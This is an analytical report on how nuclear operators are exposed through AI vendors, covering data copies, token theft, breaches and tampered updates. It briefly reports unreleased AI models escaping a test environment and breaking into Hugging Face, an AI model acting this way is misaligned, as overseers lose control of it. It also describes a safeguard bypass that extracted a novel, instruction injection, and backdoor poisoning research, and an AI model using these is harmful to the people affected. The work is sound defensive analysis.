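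Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration has been rising, but this depends on the measure. The share of the best-connected tenth has grown since late 2023, but so has the effective number. Both can rise when many small companies join a network, because the gap between large and small companies widens even though there are more large ones to choose from. The effective number is more relevant to an operator worried about joint exposure, and it gives a slightly more encouraging picture.

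To find chokepoints, the researchers used an algorithm that sorts organisations into clusters with many ties among themselves, then counted each organisation's partners outside its cluster. For AI models, OpenAI had 213 such partners, Google 177 and Anthropic 168. In computing and hardware, Nvidia had 165 and the next company, AMD, had 48. Cen and colleagues infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of these companies. That seems likely, but they did not simulate a failure, and a count of partners doesn't show how many could switch to another company within a day.

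Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models, is also among the ten organisations with the most outside partners in the models part of the map. Atomic Canyon publishes its FERMI models there. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nothing suggests that they touched the FERMI files, and Atomic Canyon presumably runs its products from its own copies. But an operator that had listed only its direct suppliers would have had no reason to think the news concerned it.

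An operator can't learn much about its own position from the map. None of the 36 starting companies is a nuclear vendor, so a company like Nuclearn would appear only if an article about one of those 36 mentioned it. The searches were in English, with the location set to San Francisco. Private contracts and most paywalled pages are missing, and press releases sometimes describe partnerships that have little substance. An operator could still use the method by starting with its own vendors and using its own contracts as the documents.

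### The case for sharing

Operators have good reasons to share suppliers. A large supplier can afford security specialists that a company with one or two plants would struggle to hire, and it can watch for attacks around the clock. It can also fix a flaw in a hosted product for every customer at once, while operators that run their own copies must each install the fix. The SharePoint attacks, for example, did not affect Microsoft's cloud customers.

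This argument is much stronger for Microsoft than for a start-up. Nuclearn raised $10.5 million in a September 2025 funding round, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and that money has to pay for product development and expansion as well as security. No one seems to have published a comparison of security at nuclear AI vendors and at the operators they serve, so an operator shouldn't assume that its vendor's security is better than its own.

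Spreading plants across many small vendors makes it less likely that one break-in reaches every plant, but it also leaves more companies to break into, and each probably gets less scrutiny from its customers. With a shared product, a plant that notices a wrong answer can get it corrected for all the others. EPRI has built a way for users to send such feedback into TroubleBot.

The benefit most specific to the nuclear industry is pooled operating experience. Serious failures are rare, so a single plant sees few, and a valve problem at one site may be the only warning another site gets. That is why it helps to have a tool like NIVA search records from the whole industry. But operators can pool their records without all using the same program to search them. INPO and EPRI were circulating such records long before NIVA existed, and Southern Nuclear already looks up operating experience with its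 own agent, though it runs on Microsoft's software.

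## Plant data held by suppliers

When an engineer uploads a document to a hosted AI tool, the service usually makes more copies than the plant's operator might expect. It copies the file when it prepares it for search, answers questions about it and backs up its data. Companies that have no contract with the operator may hold some of these copies.

### From upload to backup

When an engineer uploads a pump's maintenance history to a vendor's hosted assistant, the vendor keeps a copy, typically in storage rented from a cloud host. Vendors normally encrypt stored files, which protects the data if someone steals the disks. But the service has to decrypt the files to search them, so an intruder who controls the vendor's running software can generally read them too.

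To keep customers' data separate, a thorough vendor gives each customer its own database and encryption key, and perhaps its own machines. A cheaper method is to put every customer's files in one database, label each file with its owner, and have the program show users only the files with their company's label. A single programming mistake could then show one plant's files to another. Separate databases make that much less likely, but they don't help if an intruder steals an administrator's login that opens them all. Nuclearn's statement that it isolates every customer's environment could describe either arrangement.

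Next, the program splits the document into passages, and an embedding model, such as one of Atomic Canyon's, turns each passage into a list of numbers. The search index usually stores the passages with the numbers, so it contains a second copy of the document. The vendor or a specialist database company holds the index. Each customer may have a separate index, or customers may share one, with the program filtering results by customer.

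Storing only the embeddings, the numbers that represent each text, would not make the index safe. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) reconstructed 92 percent of short texts exactly from their embeddings. Those texts were about two dozen words long, which is enough to name a component and its fault. Longer texts are harder to recover.

When the engineer asks why the pump keeps overheating, the program finds the relevant passages and sends them to a language model with the question. If the vendor rents the model from its developer, the developer's computers also receive the plant's text. Answering a question does not change the model, so the pump's history does not carry over into its answers to the next customer. At this stage, tenants depend on the ordinary software that carries questions and answers to keep their data separate, and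 that software sometimes fails. In March 2023, without any break-in, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* (2023) added that the bug might have revealed payment details of 1.2 percent of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period.

The vendor, the cloud host and the model developer may each keep logs of this traffic so their staff can trace faults and catch misuse. This is easier when all customers' logs are in one place, so the separation between customers is probably weakest in the logs. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet, exposing more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats. Even without a plant's documents, its engineers' questions can reveal a lot. Forty questions about the same valve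 in a week, for example, would suggest a fault in it.

Backups copy this data, often to another data centre, and can remain for some time after a customer deletes the original. The contract should specify how long. One backup may contain many customers' data. If each customer's data is encrypted with its own key, the vendor can destroy a departing customer's key to make that customer's data unreadable without affecting other customers' data.

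These copies are hard to track. El-Khatib and Madani found that the industry has no accepted and efficient way to track how companies use data from networked sensors, and that it is often unclear who has legal rights to the data or to the output of AI models that process it. Document search raises the same problem. An operator clearly owns its maintenance history, but it may have to negotiate rights to the index that a vendor built from that history.

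### Whether models reveal their training data

A vendor may also want to train its models on customers' documents. If it trains one shared model on documents from several plants, the plants' data is no longer separate, because training combines information from all the documents in one set of model weights. The vendor can avoid this by training a separate model for each customer or by not training on customer data. Customers usually settle this in the contract.

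It is less clear how much an outsider could learn about the training data from such a model. El-Khatib and Madani describe model inversion, in which an attacker queries a model to reconstruct features of its training data, and membership inference, in which the attacker works out whether a particular record was in that data. They warn that such leaks could reveal a reactor's load profile or how its equipment is wearing. Their January 2026 paper cites experiments from 2015 and 2017 for these methods. Those experiments are weak evidence about today's language models, which are far larger and work differently.

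The newer evidence is mostly about books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested several models on Books3, a collection also used to train one of the FERMI models. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few famous books almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel, but even the largest models had not memorised most of the books.

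Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books, but their effectiveness varies. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and got it to reproduce about 96 percent of the same novel almost word for word. They got only about 4 percent from GPT-4.1. Both models are now old, and their successors may do better or worse.

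A plant's records are probably much harder to extract from a model than the text of Harry Potter. Models memorise text most readily when it appears many times in their training data, and the internet is full of passages from Harry Potter, whereas a pump's maintenance history might appear once. The risk is greater if a vendor further trains a finished model on a small set of plant documents, because the training may go over the same pages several times. No one seems to have published a test of this with nuclear documents.

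For a search tool like Neutron, the index is a bigger concern than the model, because the FERMI models were trained mostly on public documents and can't reproduce them the way a chatbot can.

A model can be worth stealing even if it reveals none of its training data. El-Khatib and Madani point out that a thief who copies a model for detecting equipment faults could study it away from the plant and find out which faults it misses. If several plants use the same model, they may all miss the same faults.

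### The Kudankulam leak

The leak of files about India's Kudankulam nuclear plant, which Reuters revealed in July 2026, is a well-documented example of what can happen to plant data at a supplier's supplier, although it involved no AI vendor. In 2018 the plant's operator, the state-owned Nuclear Power Corporation of India Limited (NPCIL), hired Reliance Infrastructure, part of Anil Ambani's Reliance Group, to design and build common service facilities for Units 3 and 4, which are still under construction. Reliance Infrastructure had a server at Yotta, an Indian data centre company.

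NPCIL could hardly have kept the detailed plant drawings from its contractor, Reliance Infrastructure, which had made them. According to Prokerala's *NPCIL says no sensitive data breach at Kudankulam Nuclear Power Project* (2026), NPCIL gave bidders only indicative drawings. Reliance Infrastructure then worked out the detailed drawings with the equipment manufacturers, and NPCIL reviewed and accepted them.

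Yotta noticed suspicious activity on the server on 29 May 2026. It says it stopped the activity immediately and prevented suspected ransomware from running. According to Rakesh Krishnan, an independent security researcher, nearly 19,000 files totalling 14.3 GB have been online since 11 June. The ransomware group World Leaks had posted them on its website, and Krishnan found them by searching for "KKNP", an abbreviation of the plant's name. Yotta says Reliance Infrastructure told it about the claims of a breach only at the end of June. Krishnan alerted Reuters, whose report appeared in The Straits Times on 15 July.

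Yotta's account doesn't rule out a theft, because someone could have copied the data before the ransomware was stopped. Yotta says it has been unable to verify the hackers' claims. Reliance Group acknowledged a "partial breach" of its data on the server but didn't disclose what the hackers had taken.

The files are dated from 2016 to mid-2025. They appear to include engineering drawings of support systems, supplier details, inspection and meeting records, equipment reviews and insurance policies. Reuters examined them but could not verify their authenticity. They do not seem to concern the reactors' core systems, which come from Russia's Rosatom. According to an explainer by The News Minute, there is no evidence that they include reactor control software or classified reactor designs.

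The plant's files made up about 2 percent of the 858,000 Reliance files on the World Leaks site. That suggests the thieves were after Reliance's data in general and happened to get the nuclear documents with it. World Leaks has also targeted Nike, and it usually publishes data when a company refuses to pay. An operator can therefore lose documents to criminals who have no particular interest in nuclear power.

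#### The dispute over the files

NPCIL replied on the day of the Reuters report that the information concerned only conventional service facilities like those in thermal power plants, and was unrelated to nuclear safety or security. The next day, the Indian minister Jitendra Singh said that no sensitive data had leaked and that there was no immediate need for a review, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Kudankulam Cyber Breach Didn't Expose Sensitive Data* (2026).

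Critics disagreed about what counts as sensitive. The Week's *Kudankulam data breach* (2026) argues that documents about the "balance of plant", which is everything at a nuclear station outside the reactor, need as much protection as reactor designs, because these systems help remove the heat that nuclear fuel keeps producing after shutdown. Nickolas Roth of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that assesses countries' nuclear security, told Reuters that the breach could pose a "serious" risk to the plant's safety. He said an adversary could use the files to learn who has access to the project and which systems that access covers.

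NPCIL may be right about the drawings, but that doesn't answer Roth. A list of suppliers can help an attacker even if everything they supply is conventional. The information also stays useful for a long time because the layout of a building is hard to change, unlike a stolen password, which a company can change in minutes.

But some of the criticism goes too far. A second article, The Week's *Kudankulam data breach and the security of India's nuclear infrastructure*, cites only unnamed experts for the claim that disrupting a conventional cooling system could cause a crisis in the reactor core. Reactors have dedicated safety systems to remove heat from the core, and Units 3 and 4 were not yet operating.

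The same article quotes E.A.S. Sarma, a former senior Indian official, who wants an independent investigation. NPCIL's record supports the request. According to The News Minute, NPCIL first denied reports of a cyberattack at Kudankulam in 2019, then confirmed that malware had infected an administrative computer. News of the 2026 leak also seems to have travelled slowly. The Wire's *Ransomware Group Leaks 19,000 Kudankulam Files From Reliance Server* cites sources inside the project who told The Hindu that its leaders were at first "completely clueless" about the leak. A senior NPCIL official called the files "ordinary".

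#### The parallel with AI vendors

A hosted AI tool can involve a similar chain of companies, with the AI vendor in Reliance's place and its cloud host in Yotta's. The Kudankulam case shows that a plant's files can end up online after a breach two companies away, even when the host notices something wrong and acts on it. The files concerned a single site, so the case doesn't show that one breach can expose several facilities. An operator also has more choice with an AI vendor than NPCIL had with its builder. It can choose which documents to upload, and the tool can often still be useful without the most sensitive ones.

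### How one store can expose several sites

A theft from another Indian company, Tata Electronics, did affect more than one customer. According to Pakistan Today's *India's Tata Electronics hit by cyber breach* (2026), World Leaks posted more than 200,000 files linked to Tata, including purported documents about Apple and Tesla components. The group told Reuters that it had asked for $1.5 million and published the files after Tata ignored the demand. Apple and Tesla are in different businesses, and the same theft could affect both without any connection between them. Tata said its operations had continued normally, but this did not protect customers whose designs were on the dark web.

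If an AI vendor stores documents for many nuclear operators, one theft could expose several plants. How many depends largely on how the vendor separates its customers' data. A thief might get everything at once from a shared database. Separate databases and keys might limit the theft to one customer's files, though the thief might still get them all through the vendor's administrators.

A leak can also affect plants that never gave the vendor any documents, if they share a design with one that did. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, point out that information about one facility can reveal important facts about another with the same design or layout. Nuclearn's AtomAssist, for instance, searches NuScale documents. If those documents leaked, it could matter to every future owner of a NuScale plant.

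Plants of the same design still differ. Each site has its own buildings, staff and guards, and owners modify their plants over the decades. A leaked design document is likely to be less informative about a sister plant after thirty years of repairs and upgrades than when both plants were new.

Documents that are harmless separately can also reveal more in combination. A supplier list or an inspection record alone reveals little about a plant, but together they may show which company works on which system. Lackner and Kara reached a similar conclusion after two online meetings in 2025, where AI developers and nuclear security experts generally considered the main danger to be that AI could quickly combine large amounts of detailed information. Much of that information is already public in licence applications, environmental studies and court records, but it is too extensive and technical for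 most people to piece together unaided. An AI model might even help fill in redacted passages.

Some of the experts doubted that this was new, since computers could sift large amounts of data long before the latest models. Their doubt is reasonable, and the meetings produced expert opinion rather than test results. The meetings also dealt with outsiders who misuse AI on mostly public data, and Lackner and Kara explicitly excluded weaknesses in AI systems that plants use themselves.

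But the argument probably applies more strongly to a vendor's private store. Before a regulator publishes a document, someone normally checks it for sensitive details. Nobody does that for a plant's internal records, which staff wrote for colleagues. The store also comes with a program that finds connections between documents, because customers are paying for that. An intruder who got access to this search tool as well as the files could ask it questions instead of reading millions of pages.

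Many organisations label documents one at a time, as public, internal or confidential, but a thousand internal documents together may need more protection than any one of them. Operators should consider this when deciding what to upload. Lackner and Kara recommend that the nuclear sector make data security a priority and plan it around what advanced AI models can do with the data. For an AI search tool, this could mean separate indexes for different kinds of record, so that a single login doesn't open all of them. The tool would be less useful, because an engineer investigating a fault often wants to find connections between different kinds of record.

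### Keeping the tool on site

If an operator installs the whole tool on its own computers, the documents, index, questions and logs can all stay there. This greatly reduces joint exposure, because a thief who wants the records of ten plants has to break into at least one system for each operator.

The benefit depends on everything being on site. A tool might keep the index at the plant but send each question and the passages it finds to a language model elsewhere. The vendor might also receive error reports that contain pieces of text, or have a remote connection for repairs. An operator can check by disconnecting the tool from the internet during a trial and seeing whether it still answers questions, although that won't reveal error reports that the tool saves and sends later.

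Installing a model locally does not protect information already in it. If a vendor trained a model on one customer's records and then installed copies at other plants, those copies would carry traces of the records, however well each plant protected its own server.

An index like Diablo Canyon's is also a tempting target inside the plant's business network, because an intruder or a dishonest employee could use it to quickly search documents that are otherwise spread across many separate systems. The assistant therefore needs to follow the same access rules as the original records. If an employee isn't allowed to open a document, the assistant shouldn't summarise it for them.

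Keeping an operator's own AI tool on site doesn't protect copies of plant data that suppliers control. At Kudankulam, the files were on a contractor's server. A contractor like that might upload its drawings to a hosted AI assistant, and the operator might not know unless it asked.

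## Supplier logins, connections and flaws in shared products

An AI vendor can expose documents it has never copied. Many AI tools search files directly in a customer's email, document store or maintenance software. To do that, a tool needs a login that works without anyone typing a password, and the vendor usually stores that login. Someone who steals it can read whatever the tool could read, and a vendor with two hundred customers may keep two hundred such logins in one place.

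### How an AI tool gets standing access

An AI vendor usually logs in to a customer's systems with an access token, a long string of characters that works for anyone who holds it. When an administrator connects an AI tool to the company's document store, the store lists the permissions the tool has requested. If the administrator approves them, the store sends the vendor a token, which typically expires within hours. So that the administrator doesn't have to approve the tool again every day, the store may also issue a refresh token, which the vendor can exchange for new access tokens for months.

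This system, OAuth, is safer than giving the vendor a password, because the administrator can limit what the token can access and cancel it without affecting anyone else. But the extra login check, such as a code sent to a phone, happens only when the administrator approves the connection, so a thief with the token doesn't have to pass it.

An older method is the API key, which an administrator creates in one program and pastes into another. Many of these keys never expire.

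A document connector is software that uses a token or key to fetch files. It may have access to one folder or to every file the company has. Administrators can be tempted to approve full access because staff complain when a search tool misses a document.

Tools that run on the operator's own premises may need no outside token, but the vendor's engineers sometimes have a remote support account for repairs. The operator can keep that account switched off until something breaks.

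AI agents need the most access. An agent that opens work orders or edits records for a user needs permission to write as well as read, so someone who stole its token could also alter records. Agents may also follow instructions hidden in documents they read, so an outsider could misuse an agent's access without stealing its token.

### The theft from Salesloft's Drift

The main public case involving an AI vendor is the August 2025 theft of tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Salesloft, a sales software company, had acquired Drift the year before. Companies typically connect Drift to their other systems to track these conversations, according to The Record. Many had connected it to Salesforce, a hosted service for customer records.

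Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident investigators, and published the findings on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The intrusion began on 22 March 2025. Until June, the intruder had access to Salesloft's account at GitHub, a website where companies store program code, and downloaded code from it. The intruder then entered the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems. Nobody has publicly explained how the intruder first got into the GitHub account.

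From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The intruder then searched the data for passwords and keys to other services. In its report on the campaign, Google judged that the main aim was to collect credentials (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The tokens were genuine, so the thefts didn't depend on a flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

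At Cloudflare, which provides internet security and delivery services, the intruder copied the text of customers' support cases in just over three minutes, according to Salesforce Ben.

#### How the companies cut off access

On 20 August, two days after the last known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. This kept the intruder from returning but came too late to protect data already taken. Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was affected.

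Salesloft initially said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. By 28 August, Google had found that this was wrong, because the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in what Google called a very small number of accounts. Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, but didn't restore some of its connections to other software until later.

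Salesloft could disable all the affected OAuth tokens at once by replacing its own central keys. It couldn't do this for customers who had connected Drift with API keys, who had to find and revoke each key themselves in the software Drift was connected to.

#### How many organisations, and what they lost

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, The Hacker News had counted 22 that confirmed they were affected, and *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, a website that collects their statements, lists 31. The true number is probably between 31 and 700, since many companies never announce a breach. None of the 31 is a nuclear operator, and nearly half sell security products or services, though this may only mean that security companies are more willing to announce a breach.

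Most of the victims lost business contact details and correspondence with their customers. The correspondence was the more serious loss, because people asking for technical help sometimes paste in logs or passwords. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 tokens for its own services. It saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all.

A nuclear operator that had never heard of Drift could therefore have been exposed if one of its engineers had pasted a password into a support request to a company that used Drift. There is no report that this happened, but an operator would find it very hard to rule out, because a list of its suppliers wouldn't show which chat agent each supplier had on its website.

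### What limits a token theft

Some victims lost much less than others because of choices they had made before the theft. The software company Dynatrace doesn't keep support cases in Salesforce, so it lost only business contact information. In the email thefts, the intruder could reach only the mailboxes that customers had connected to Drift. Narrow permissions are therefore probably the most reliable protection, although the data they leave exposed can still be sensitive. Elastic, another software company, had only one mailbox exposed, but a few messages in it contained credentials that may still have worked.

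Larsen and colleagues sensibly recommend limiting how long a Salesforce session can last. Short lifetimes work best against someone who steals a batch of tokens and tries to use them later. They offer less protection against a thief who acts quickly. Even if every token had expired after an hour, a thief who needed three minutes per customer could have copied data from 20 customers one after another, or from many more at the same time. An intruder who is still inside the vendor's systems can also collect new tokens as the old ones expire.

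A vendor can also encrypt each customer's tokens with a separate key. As with stored documents, this protects against a thief who copies the database, but much less against an intruder who controls the running service. Separate credentials for each customer can also slow the response to an emergency. Salesloft could disable all the OAuth tokens quickly because it managed the keys centrally, but a vendor with hundreds of separate credentials would have to cancel each one or automate the job in advance.

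Customers can restrict which internet addresses a token works from. Clari/Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of addresses. A customer that accepted Drift's tokens only from those addresses would have blocked a thief using stolen tokens from anywhere else, but not one working from inside Drift's servers.

Separation within the vendor helped too. Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance in Salesloft's main sales application and verified that the application was technically separate from Drift. An AI vendor with both a document search tool and an agent that edits maintenance records could separate them in the same way, so that a break-in at one doesn't give access to the other.

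An operator can export selected files to the tool instead of giving the vendor a login. The vendor then holds copies of those files, but a thief can't use the connection to reach anything else. This seems to work well for procedures that change once a year, but less well for maintenance records that change every hour, because the tool's copies would soon be out of date.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

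AI vendors also give outside companies access to their systems for tasks such as sales and personnel management. In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered the business systems of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, through flaws in software used for such tasks. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws.

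*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) relays the Washington Post's account. The startup, Cathedral, says its agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages in less than 12 hours. Anthropic says Cathedral reached only a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, after spending days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both accounts of the timing could be right if Cathedral started counting when it turned to outside software.

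凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report that also draws on the Post, says that, according to Anthropic, the systems the agents reached held business contact details for some customers and partners, along with basic user account records. Cathedral did not reach customers' messages to Claude, Claude's replies, the code of the AI systems or the model weights. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It then disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

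Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. In a draft report, Cathedral argued that weaknesses in ordinary business software were enough to endanger the infrastructure of the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, had not fully followed the bounty's rules and had not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Both companies had something to gain from their version, because Cathedral sells security tools to companies and the US government, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

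Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, though this is a hard problem that many companies share. That seems about right. A nuclear operator whose AI tool uses Claude had no reason to think its documents had leaked, but a list of customer contacts would help someone write convincing fake messages to those customers.

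Cathedral told the software suppliers about the flaws but has not named them publicly. Other companies use the same software, so the flaws could have let someone into their systems too. Anthropic says it has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws, but it can't see into those systems.

In an earlier case, which seems to have involved a contractor, outsiders reportedly got access in April 2026 to Mythos, an Anthropic model restricted to selected organisations. A commentator quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) argued that the controls had failed at their weakest point, before the model's abilities mattered.

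### Flaws in widely used products

A flaw in a shared product can expose many facilities even if nobody has broken into the supplier, because an attacker can use the same flaw against one customer after another.

#### SharePoint

The SharePoint attacks of July 2025 hit the US nuclear weapons agency and many other organisations. The Dutch company Eye Security, which had raised the alarm, counted about 400 victims. The Department of Energy, to which the agency belongs, said the attack had affected a very small number of systems. Nobody has reported a theft of classified information.

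Attackers had copied cryptographic keys from some servers and could use them to return after Microsoft's fix, so Microsoft told customers to replace the keys as well. Stolen tokens also keep working after the vendor repairs its systems, unless someone cancels them.

AI now finds such flaws very quickly. In April 2026, Mythos found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, according to a ProPublica article by Dudley and Burke on Techdirt's *bug hunting* page. A Microsoft manager described "a mad dash" to fix them. It is better that Microsoft finds the bugs before attackers do, and many may be hard to exploit. But every fix Microsoft releases for SharePoint servers creates work for the operators that run them, and attackers can study the fix to learn where the flaw was.

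#### Connectors for AI tools

The software that connects AI tools to other systems has flaws too. Much of it now follows the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the security company Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the standard. In controlled experiments, its researchers bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services and found ways AI tools could expose private networks. In late November 2026, fixes existed for the five flaws Alt Security had made public, but not for many of those it had reported privately.

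The researchers didn't report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. But two competing nuclear AI vendors could easily use the same connector program and share its flaws.

#### Trellix

In May 2026, the security company Trellix disclosed that someone had gained access to part of its source code repository. Expert Insights' *Trellix Confirms Source Code Repository Breach* (2026) reports that Trellix's products reach more than 50,000 customers and 200 million devices. Some nuclear operators use these products, though there seems to be no public list of them.

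Trellix acknowledged the breach of a code repository, hired forensic experts and notified the police (Paganini, 2026). It also said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the code or affected its software release process (SOCRadar, 2026). A criminal group called RansomHouse later claimed responsibility and posted screenshots that allegedly show Trellix's internal systems (ThaiCERT, 2026).

An intruder could search stolen code for unknown flaws or for passwords that programmers had left in it. One who could change the code might tamper with an update. Security software is an attractive target because it usually has extensive control over the machines it protects. Trellix's statement came too early to rule out later misuse of the code. At Salesloft, for example, the intruder got into the code in March and stole customers' data in August.

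### The four cases compared

| Case | Point of entry | Customers reached | What was taken | Plant control systems touched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Salesloft's GitHub account, then tokens stored for Drift | 31 listed as confirmed; more than 700 potentially affected | Contact details, support correspondence, some credentials | None reported |
| Cathedral and Anthropic, 2026 | Outside business software that Anthropic used | No customer systems reported; some customers' contact details exposed | Cathedral viewed internal records and messages; how much it copied is unclear | None reported |
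| SharePoint, 2025 | Flaw in customers' own SharePoint servers | About 400 | Varied by victim; no classified data reported from the nuclear weapons agency | None reported |
| Trellix, 2026 | Part of the source code repository; how the intruder got in is not public | None reported | Trellix confirmed access to code; RansomHouse claims more | None reported |

The nuclear weapons agency is the only victim named here that has nuclear facilities, so these cases hardly tested whether an intruder could get from a supplier to a reactor's controls.

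Drift is the closest match to a nuclear AI vendor with many customers, because a single theft gave the intruder working logins to all of Drift's customers. The SharePoint attackers, by contrast, had to break into each victim separately. But Drift's tokens mostly opened sales and support records, while a nuclear vendor's might open maintenance histories and procedures. Neither Atomic Canyon nor Nuclearn appears to have published how it stores its customers' tokens, or whether its installations use them. An operator can check part of this itself, because a document store's administrator can usually see which outside programs have access and what each is allowed to do.

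## Tampered models, data and software updates

An intruder in a vendor's systems can also alter the product. The vendor then sends the altered version to its customers in a normal update, and they install it because they trust the vendor.

*A novel approach for analyzing the nuclear supply chain cyber-attack surface* (Eggers, 2021) maps the places where someone could tamper with the digital equipment that measures and controls a nuclear plant. For example, more than a dozen organisations around the world may help to design, program, build and test a transmitter, a fairly simple device that turns a sensor's reading into a signal. Someone could tamper with it at any of these organisations, in storage or in transit between them. Eggers considers the handovers the weakest points, because a software developer with a secure office may still send its work through an insecure channel.

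Someone who tampers early in the supply chain can reach many products but usually can't tell which plant each will end up in. Eggers therefore expects attacks on a particular plant to come later in the chain, when the destination is known. An AI vendor that sells only to nuclear operators is an exception, because it is near the end of the chain but still supplies many plants.

An AI tool's supply chain starts with the publishers of its training text. The vendor's build system packages the program and model, and the release server sends them to the plants. The documents the tool searches often arrive separately. An alteration at any stage can reach everyone further down the chain. Documents are the easiest to check, followed by code and then models.

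### Program code

Vendors normally digitally sign a program before releasing it. The vendor's computer calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and the customer's computer checks the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone alters the file after signing, but it succeeds if someone altered the file before the vendor signed it, or signed an altered file with a stolen key. Eggers mentions the suspicion that the makers of Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment site, used keys stolen from two manufacturers.

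#### SolarWinds

The best-known case of a vendor signing an altered program involved SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, planted a program on the company's build system. The program replaced one source code file with an altered version during the build. SolarWinds signed the result and began sending it out as an ordinary update in March 2020. The security company FireEye discovered the tampering that December, after finding intruders in its own network.

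SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed the update, but the intruders broke into far fewer of them. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, roughly 0.6 percent of the 18,000. The Department of Energy, one of the nine agencies, said the malware had reached only its business networks. The other customers still had to check whether the intruders had broken into their systems.

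Ordinary tests would probably not have caught the code added in the update, because Orion still worked as intended and the code stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation. It is much harder to show that a program does nothing beyond its intended functions than to show that it performs them.

A tampered update has reached a nuclear facility too. Eggers describes a 2014 incident at Japan's Monju reactor, where an employee downloaded a software update onto a control room computer connected to the business network. The update contained malware that sent company data to outsiders.

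#### Shai-Hulud

Vendors don't write all of their own code. Eggers cites a 2019 analysis of 500 applications, which found that the average application contained more than 450 components and that 85 percent of these were open source, meaning anyone can read and reuse them. Programmers download many such components from public libraries like npm, which supplies JavaScript packages.

In September 2025 a self-spreading program, or worm, known as Shai-Hulud got into the npm package registry. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and keys. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to the programmer's own packages. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that it had compromised more than 500 packages. A second wave in November infected hundreds of packages, and the security company Wiz counted more than 25,000 affected code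 repositories belonging to about 350 users.

The infected packages came from programmers' real accounts, so checking who had published them would not have exposed the infection. The worm could have infected a nuclear AI vendor that no one had targeted, though there is no report that it did.

In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of today's cryptography. The findings don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, so vendors have a reason to move their signatures to them. However, the companies didn't name any algorithms, and their announcement doesn't establish that anyone can forge a signature on an update.

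### Trained models

A programmer reading source code may notice something odd, but nobody can reliably read the billions of numbers in a trained model to find out how it will behave in every situation. A signature on the model file shows that the vendor released it, but not what the model learned.

Data poisoning means tampering with a model by adding harmful examples to its training data. One form creates a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor. The model behaves normally until a certain word, phrase or situation appears, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. An attacker might prefer a backdoor to a model that is always wrong, which customers would soon stop using.

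#### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, as many researchers had assumed. If so, large models would be hard to poison, because even 0.1 percent of their data is an enormous amount of text. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly.

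They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the ordinary text and used them to train the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers also varied the amount of ordinary text for the two smaller sizes and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

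One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text. The researchers measured the effect by comparing how unpredictable the models' output was with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale meant noticeably worse text, and 250 documents produced an increase of more than 200 at every size.

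These results suggest that a vendor can't rely on a large amount of clean data to offset a little bad data. Spot checks don't help much either. If 250 documents in a collection of 100 million are poisoned, someone who reads 10,000 at random has only about a 1-in-40 chance of seeing a poisoned one.

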